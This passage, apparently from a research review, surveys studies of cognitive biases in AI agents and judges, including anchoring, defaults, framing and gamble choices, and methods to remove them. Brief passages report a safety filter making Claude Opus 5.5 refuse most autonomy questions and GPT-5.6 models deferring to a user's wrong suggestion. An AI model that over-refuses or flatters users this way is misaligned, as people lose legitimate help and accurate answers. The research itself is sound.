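Results from a forecasting task are consistent with the result for beliefs. The models saw a chart of a random process and predicted its next value. The larger models correctly judged how much each value depended on the previous one, while the smaller models overestimated it, as people do. But on a harder version of the task, which required forecasting five steps ahead, the larger models made the same mistake.

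All 12 models date from 2024 or earlier, before reasoning models became common, so the rise in human-like preferences is a finding about models from that period.

### Newer models calculate more

On choices between gambles, later models moved the other way. For Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, the basic task was a choice between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 tokens or none. The researchers raised the sure amount from 5 to 15 and found the point at which the model switched to it. They then changed details that shouldn't matter, such as which option came first or whether all the offers appeared together, and measured how far the switching point moved:

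instability = highest switching point − lowest switching point

The tests covered 15 OpenAI models from five generations, GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, in up to three sizes each. Instability generally fell with each generation and was lower in larger models, though GPT-5.4's two smaller versions were exceptions. The switching point of the full-size models rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, and because the offers rose one token at a time, a model that compares averages would switch at 9.49, as GPT-5.6 did.

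Mikaelson and colleagues argue that the two trends are connected. A calculation gives the same result whichever option comes first, so a model that decides by calculating also becomes stable. Their evidence is that older models switched closer to 10 when they could reason before answering or see all the offers together, both of which make the calculation easier.

If this explanation is right, the stability may not carry over to shopping, because two bouquets, for example, have no average payoffs to compare. The researchers similarly found that models were less stable in realistic stories that didn't make clear which goal or rule should decide the choice.

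Claude Opus 5 is the main exception. Rewording the task or reordering the options hardly affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Changing the order moved Opus 5's switching point by 0.95 tokens, and showing the offers together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. These larger shifts make Opus 5 less stable than the others by the paper's own definition, although the paper's text describes it as more stable.

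A later model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused so many of the questions that the researchers excluded it from their analysis. In a task about its own autonomy, it refused 89 percent of the time when the gamble came first and 1 percent when the sure option did. Opus 5 had refused none. The refusals came from a safety filter that gave no reason, so they may be weak evidence of how the model itself makes choices, but they still affect users.

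Newer models also relied less on information in the stories. Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families in scenarios that varied who would benefit and what was at stake. The scenario changed GPT-4o's choices in 10 cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 13, but their successors' choices in only one. Older models, like newer ones, usually calculated the average payoff correctly, but they more often based their choices on the story instead. When the GPT models chose the option with the higher average payoff, 35 percent of the older model's explanations ignored the story, compared with 93 percent of the newer model's.

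GPT-5.6 Sol switched at the same point whether the tokens were for itself or for a person. Ignoring such details isn't always an improvement, since a careful adviser might take less risk with a client's money than with their own.

In shopping tests, newer models are better at noticing when one product has a real advantage. When Allouah and colleagues made one product 1 percent cheaper than the rest, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63 percent of the time, compared with about 9 percent for the later GPT-4.1. Newer models still made mistakes when one product was rated only 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 missed it in about 15 percent of trials and Claude Sonnet 4 in 28.7 percent.

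Newer models can also acquire a bias. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol direct far more of their criticisms at the appendix than GPT-5 does when reviewing scientific papers. This may be partly because they read the appendix more closely, but it is still a problem if those criticisms matter less than ones about the main text.

### Anchors, suggestions and majority opinions

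Longer reasoning did not reliably weaken anchoring or five other biases in Kraishan's experiment. He set reasoning limits from 0 to 8,192 tokens and recorded how many tokens the models used in 12,350 answers. The limit was a poor guide to how much a model reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more tokens as the limit rose, but averaged only about 620 at the highest limit. GPT-5.1 used about 117 at every limit above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit.

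Averaged over the 30 questions, reasoning models shifted slightly more than matched models without reasoning, by 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval −0.010 to 0.074). No model's bias fell reliably as it used more tokens. The doubt about the direction of Kraishan's scores doesn't affect this result, because he measured the size of each shift, not its direction. But no condition averaged much more than 1,600 tokens, so the experiment is weak evidence about agents that reason for many thousands.

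Results from negotiation are also mixed. When a seller opened with a high price, the reasoning model o1 made about the same extra concessions as GPT-4o, while QwQ conceded less than the model it was built on.

*The Bias is in the Details* reports that larger models were generally less biased, and that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 did better than models of similar size without reasoning training. Kraishan, however, reports that their advantage was specific to framing.

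*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested models as judges of other models' answers, with thinking switched on and off, and added cues such as a claim that most people preferred one answer. On difficult chat questions, judges that reasoned were 5 to 12 points more consistent, depending on the cue. Unlike the agents in the grocery shop, the judges could read both answers and work out which was better. That may be why reasoning did not make the majority opinion more influential, as one might have expected it to.

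A score from an earlier review is a similar hint, and its effect doesn't follow model size. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seeing an earlier score shifted the ratings given by seven of the eight models. The largest shifts were in Llama 3.2 3B (0.71 standard deviations) and the far more capable GPT-4.1 (0.67). Llama 3.3 70B's ratings shifted by only 0.09.

*AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier positive or negative messages in a conversation influence a later judgement. Among Claude models, the effect fell slightly with size, from 0.22 standard deviations in Haiku 4.5 to 0.17 in Opus 4.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared more susceptible than the smaller Flash version, but its data were incomplete.

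When a user suggested a wrong answer, the effect of model size differed more sharply between companies. In another of their search experiments, Xiao and Yu added a sentence to the question in which the user named a wrong answer, said they weren't sure and asked the agent to check. This lowered accuracy by 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but had no detectable effect on the larger Claude models, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Size made little difference between the two GPT-5.6 models, with accuracy falling by 43.5 points for Luna and 42 for the larger Sol.

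### Do capable models ignore empty cues and follow evidence?

The grocery results suggest that more capable models may be influenced less by cues that carry no information and more by cues that look like evidence. This hypothesis might reconcile these studies, and the table compares the results with it.

| Cue | Information in it | Greater capability | Effect of the cue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
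| Preselected product | Little | More reasoning | Weaker, mainly in two models | Halimeh and colleagues |
| Preselected product | Little | Larger model | Weaker | Halimeh and colleagues |
| Order of answers | None | More reasoning | Mostly weaker | Li and colleagues |
| Order of answers | None | Larger model | Uneven unless the model reasons | Li and colleagues |
| Order of search results | Little | Larger model | Stronger from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5, unclear in GPT-5.6 | Xiao and Yu |
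| Order and layout of a gamble | None | Larger or newer model | Mostly weaker in OpenAI models | Mikaelson and colleagues |
| Tone of earlier messages | Little | Larger model | Slightly weaker in Claude | *AMEL* |
| Satisfaction label | Some | More reasoning | Stronger, mainly in small models | Halimeh and colleagues |
| Satisfaction label | Some | Larger model | Stronger | Halimeh and colleagues |
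| User's wrong suggestion | Some | Larger model | Weaker in Claude, unchanged in GPT-5.6 | Xiao and Yu |
| Claimed majority opinion | Some | More reasoning | Weaker | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* |
| Earlier score | Some | Larger model | No clear trend | *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* |
| Story around a gamble | Some | Newer model | Weaker in four of seven families | Mikaelson and colleagues |
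| Six biases in management questions | Varies | More reasoning | No reliable change | Kraishan |
| Manipulative web pages | Varies | More reasoning | Stronger in one benchmark, weaker in another | DECEPTICON, CAVEAT |

Longer reasoning generally reduced the influence of cues that carry no information. Ticked boxes and answer order had less influence when models reasoned more, and in the basket game GPT-5 took the default less often at medium effort than at minimal effort. The pattern has clear exceptions for model size and generation. Opus 5 was more sensitive to the order of search results than Sonnet 5, and it was the least stable of the four leading models on gambles. Gain and loss wording also adds no facts, but larger models gave more human-like answers to the older preference questions, which included a framing test.

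The part about evidence has much less support. It rests mainly on the satisfaction label, which agents already followed so often that the rate could hardly increase. Reasoning made judges less responsive to a claimed majority, larger Claude models resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and newer models ignored stories that older ones had taken into account.

Whether the model can work out a correct answer explains more of the results. Judges could compare two texts, the gambles had averages that a model could calculate, and each of CAVEAT's marketplaces had one best product. In those cases, reasoning or a more capable model reduced the influence of cues, whether or not they carried information. The grocery shop, by contrast, had no correct choice of bread. A model that reasons there may look for a justification, and a satisfaction label provides a better one than a tick. DECEPTICON's request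 for "the best Air Fryer" was equally open, and a longer reasoning budget led Gemini 2.5 Flash to treat a sales message as a clue.

The large losses in GPT-5.6 fit this account less easily, because the questions had answers and the documents containing them were available. The search records suggest that the models lost accuracy because they found less evidence against the user's wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Luna tended to include that answer in its searches, which then returned more documents supporting it. The share of runs in which any contradicting document appeared fell by 55.5 points for Luna and 41 for Sol, close to the losses in accuracy. When Sol opened a contradicting document, it never repeated the user's mistake.

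## Can instructions, checks or training remove the effects?

No remedy has removed these effects across all models, and several remedies also make models less responsive to useful information. Human supervision, examples of human play and warnings about dark patterns helped only partly. Stating a preference works only if the user thinks to mention the right one. Developers can also change the form of the answer, the wording of the question or the model itself.

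### Asking for five estimates instead of one

People's estimates can become more accurate when one person makes several and averages them. Jhang tested whether something similar would reduce bias in models. In one format, the model gives a single number. In the other, it gives five estimates in one reply, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and the final answer is their weighted average:

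final estimate = sum of (weight × estimate)

One question was how likely a keen birdwatcher was to drive a truck for a living and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 percent directly. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5 to 5 percent and averaged 1.9 percent.

The anchoring test paired 50 factual questions with numbers described as random or reliable. For defaults, Jhang wrote 32 everyday decisions between two options, and models estimated the probability that one option was better for the person described. In one version, the prompt said that one option had been preselected at random and that switching cost nothing. In another, an independent adviser who had reviewed the person's circumstances recommended one of the options. Jhang measured how far the estimate moved when the default or the recommendation changed from one option to the other.

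Each cell in the table gives the effect with one estimate, then with five.

| Model | Random anchor (index) | Random default (points) | Informed advice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 → −0.03 | 0 → 0 | 50 → 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 → −0.04 | −1 → −1 | 53 → 49 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0 → 2 | 66 → 59 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 0.03 → −0.01 | 0 → 0 | 72 → 58 |
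| gpt-oss-120B | 0.04 → 0.20 | 1 → 5 | 50 → 27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.95 → 0.34 | 0 → 6 | 64 → 36 |

In most cases there was little bias to remove. Random defaults had almost no effect with a single estimate, and random status quo labels also had almost no effect. Only Qwen3 8B seemed strongly anchored, and its improvement could have been due to chance (interval for the change −1.99 to 0.77). It did respond more to reliable numbers, so the format may have helped this small model distinguish them from random ones.

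Most clearly, informed advice lost influence in five of the six rows. The scenarios don't establish how much weight the advice deserved, so part of this drop could be an improvement. But the models did not become clearly more resistant to random labels.

In a related test with a clearer right answer, Jhang told models that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. With five estimates instead of one, gpt-oss-120B's average shortfall from 100 percent grew from 7 to 18 points, while Sonnet 5.5's shrank from 25 to 21. Of 45 tests that Jhang registered in advance, only gpt-oss-120B's increase clearly exceeded the minimum size he had set as important.

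A follow-up with four models, including Qwen3 8B, separated the effect of asking for weights from the effect of using them. In one task, models received either the success rates or the failure rates of two groups and had to give the overall chance of success. In the other, they had to combine a background rate with new evidence.

| Form of answer | Gap between success and failure wording (points) | Error when combining evidence (points) |
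|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Written arithmetic, then one estimate | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Five estimates without weights | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Five estimates with weights | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Asking the model for weights made both results worse. Ignoring those weights afterwards changed the results by less than 0.1 points, so the request itself must have altered the estimates.

Writing out the arithmetic removed the framing gap, which suggests that these models had been responding to the wording instead of calculating. This may not help with the disease problem, where both options have the same average outcome.

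A more specific instruction could increase a model's error. In a smaller test, Jhang told models to write down a starting point, an adjustment and a final estimate, and not to copy a background percentage as the answer. On the success-rate task, this reduced the error of the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 from 14.9 to 10.2 points but roughly doubled GPT-4o Mini's, from 13.7 to 28.5, apparently because GPT-4o Mini adjusted too far.

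### Telling a model to ignore something

In another of Jhang's tests, models read how a situation had turned out, then estimated how likely that outcome would have seemed beforehand. A single sentence telling them to set the outcome aside lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's estimates by 48 points and gpt-oss-120B's by 50, but Sonnet 5.5's by only 4.

The change is so large that it probably comes more from clarifying the question than from removing the bias. Without the instruction, some models may have answered as if asked what had happened. In five of the six set-ups, estimates made with the instruction were also 2 to 8 points lower than the same model's estimates when it was not given the outcome. This looks like overcorrection, although Jhang does not identify the cause.

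The results for random defaults may have a similar explanation. Agents in the mock grocery shop kept most preselected products, but the default hardly affected Jhang's models, which were told it had been selected at random. We would expect this difference if models normally treat a default as a recommendation. However, Jhang did not test an unexplained default, and the models in that study were judging what was best for someone else, not buying anything.

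Anchoring can be harder to remove. Jhang notes that Lou and Sun found anchoring in stronger GPT models even after telling them to ignore the anchor or reason step by step. An effect that persists despite a clear instruction is unlikely to come only from misunderstanding what the user wants. Keeping the anchoring number out of the prompt may be safer. For defaults, shopping software could show the agent both delivery options unticked and require it to choose one, though this would also hide any useful recommendation the default conveyed.

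General advice to be careful is less reliable. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told three models to think carefully and use only objective facts. Using the management questions from Malberg and colleagues, they measured how often a model's answer was the same with and without a biasing cue, so a higher rate means less influence from the cue. The instruction raised the rate from 18 to 24 percent for framing, but lowered it from 33 to 17 percent for mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source). Across the whole set, the rate fell by 4.4 points.

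These figures may overstate the harm. In the published examples, only the question with the cue includes the instruction. The instruction could therefore have lowered the match rate by changing answers for reasons unrelated to the bias.

The reported success with option order is also hard to interpret. On opinion questions, models' choices depended much less on position, by 40.5 points on the benchmark's scale, when the prompt included a note that the order was random. But the researchers shuffled the options at the same time, which could explain much of the improvement.

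### Considering the opposite wording

In *DeFrame*, Lim, Kim and Whang (2026) had models compare two wordings of a question before giving a final answer. The model first answers the original question. It then rewrites the question with the opposite wording, for example turning "men are more rational than women" into "women are more emotional than men". It uses both versions to write a short guideline for answering them fairly, then revises its first answer. This takes four calls to the model instead of one.

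The method targets stereotypes, not gains and losses. In the main benchmark, a short scenario mentions people from two groups and asks a question that the scenario doesn't settle, so "unknown" is the correct answer. The researchers measured:

framing disparity = bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B had a bias score of −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording, a disparity of −41. Across eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method reduced the average size of the disparity by 92 percent and the average bias by 93 percent. Other debiasing prompts usually also reduced the average bias, but often left a disparity between the two wordings.

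Most of the benefit may come from having the model revise its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, revision alone reduced the disparity on disability questions from 12.3 to 2.1 points, and the full method reduced it to 0.2. On gender questions, the full method only reduced it from 3.9 to 2.5.

The benchmark also rewards caution:

bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × share of biased answers − 1)

A model that always answers "unknown" has perfect accuracy on these questions, so it scores zero with both wordings. The score therefore can't distinguish a fairer model from one that has become reluctant to answer. Telling them apart would require questions where the scenario does identify the right person.

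Stating the chances of both success and failure in one prompt may be enough to remove the effect of gain-loss framing. It did so in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which suggests that the effect depends partly on the model seeing only one description.

### Changing the model itself

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can alter them while it is answering, a method called activation steering. Huang and colleagues compared prompts saying that mental shortcuts usually work well with matching prompts saying that shortcuts can cause errors. The average difference between the resulting internal states gave them a direction to subtract:

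new state = old state − strength × direction

With the best settings, steering reduced the share of biased answers by 26 to 32 percent in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. But steering in random directions worked about as well. The difference between learned and random directions was not statistically significant in any of eight comparisons, and in three of them the random directions reduced bias more. Those three cases cast doubt on Huang and colleagues' argument that the learned directions have a small, consistent advantage. Steering may reduce bias mainly by disrupting the model, much as a weak agent can avoid a dark pattern by getting stuck before reaching it.

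Strong steering also damaged other abilities. Huang and colleagues ran 25 general benchmarks, but mostly with weaker steering than the settings that reduced bias most. Llama's average benchmark score fell by less than 1 point at a strength that reduced bias by only 5 to 9 percent. Steering Qwen against judgement biases, which include anchoring and status quo bias, reduced biased answers by about 14 percent and lowered its average benchmark score by 19 points. The results do not show that a single setting can greatly reduce bias and preserve general ability.

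Resetting the attention heads that Gupta and colleagues identified worked much better than resetting random ones. But the method requires the model's internal states from a prompt without the cue, and a developer who has such a prompt could use it instead.

Training could teach a model when a cue deserves attention. Huang and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wei and colleagues that used synthetic training examples to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. Whether similar training would help with defaults depends on the examples. If every preselected box in the shops used for training works against the user, the model may learn to untick them all, including a delivery option the user needs.

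### When a remedy goes too far

An agent that ignored every default, rating and stock notice would avoid their influence, but it would often shop badly. Ratings can reveal a faulty product, and an accurate low-stock notice matters to someone who needs six matching chairs.

Suppose that in 70 of 100 orders, a shop preselects the better of two options. An agent that always accepts the default picks the better option 70 times. One that ignores the default and has no other information is right about 50 times, and one that always rejects it is right 30 times. If the shop preselects whatever earns it the most money, always accepting could be the worst policy. An agent needs to know how the shop chose the default, or to check the options itself.

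A fair test of a remedy therefore needs both informative and uninformative versions of the same cue. The figures in this invented example are the percentage points that a ticked box adds to an option's chance of selection.

| | Box ticked at random | Box ticked by someone who knows the user's needs |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 40 | 45 |
| Remedy A | 5 | 5 |
| Remedy B | 5 | 40 |

The two remedies would score equally on a test that used only random defaults, even though remedy A also discards good advice. Jhang's comparison of random defaults with informed advice comes close to a design that could distinguish them, but it measures how far estimates move, not whether people get what they need.

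When testing a remedy on shopping tasks, researchers should also record whether the order met the user's requirements, what it cost and whether the agent finished the task. They should run the remedy on pages without any cue, to check whether it makes the agent less capable in general, and compare it with a sham version, such as a neutral instruction of the same length or steering in a random direction. A method that makes four calls to the model should also have to beat an ordinary agent that uses the same amount of computation to check its order.
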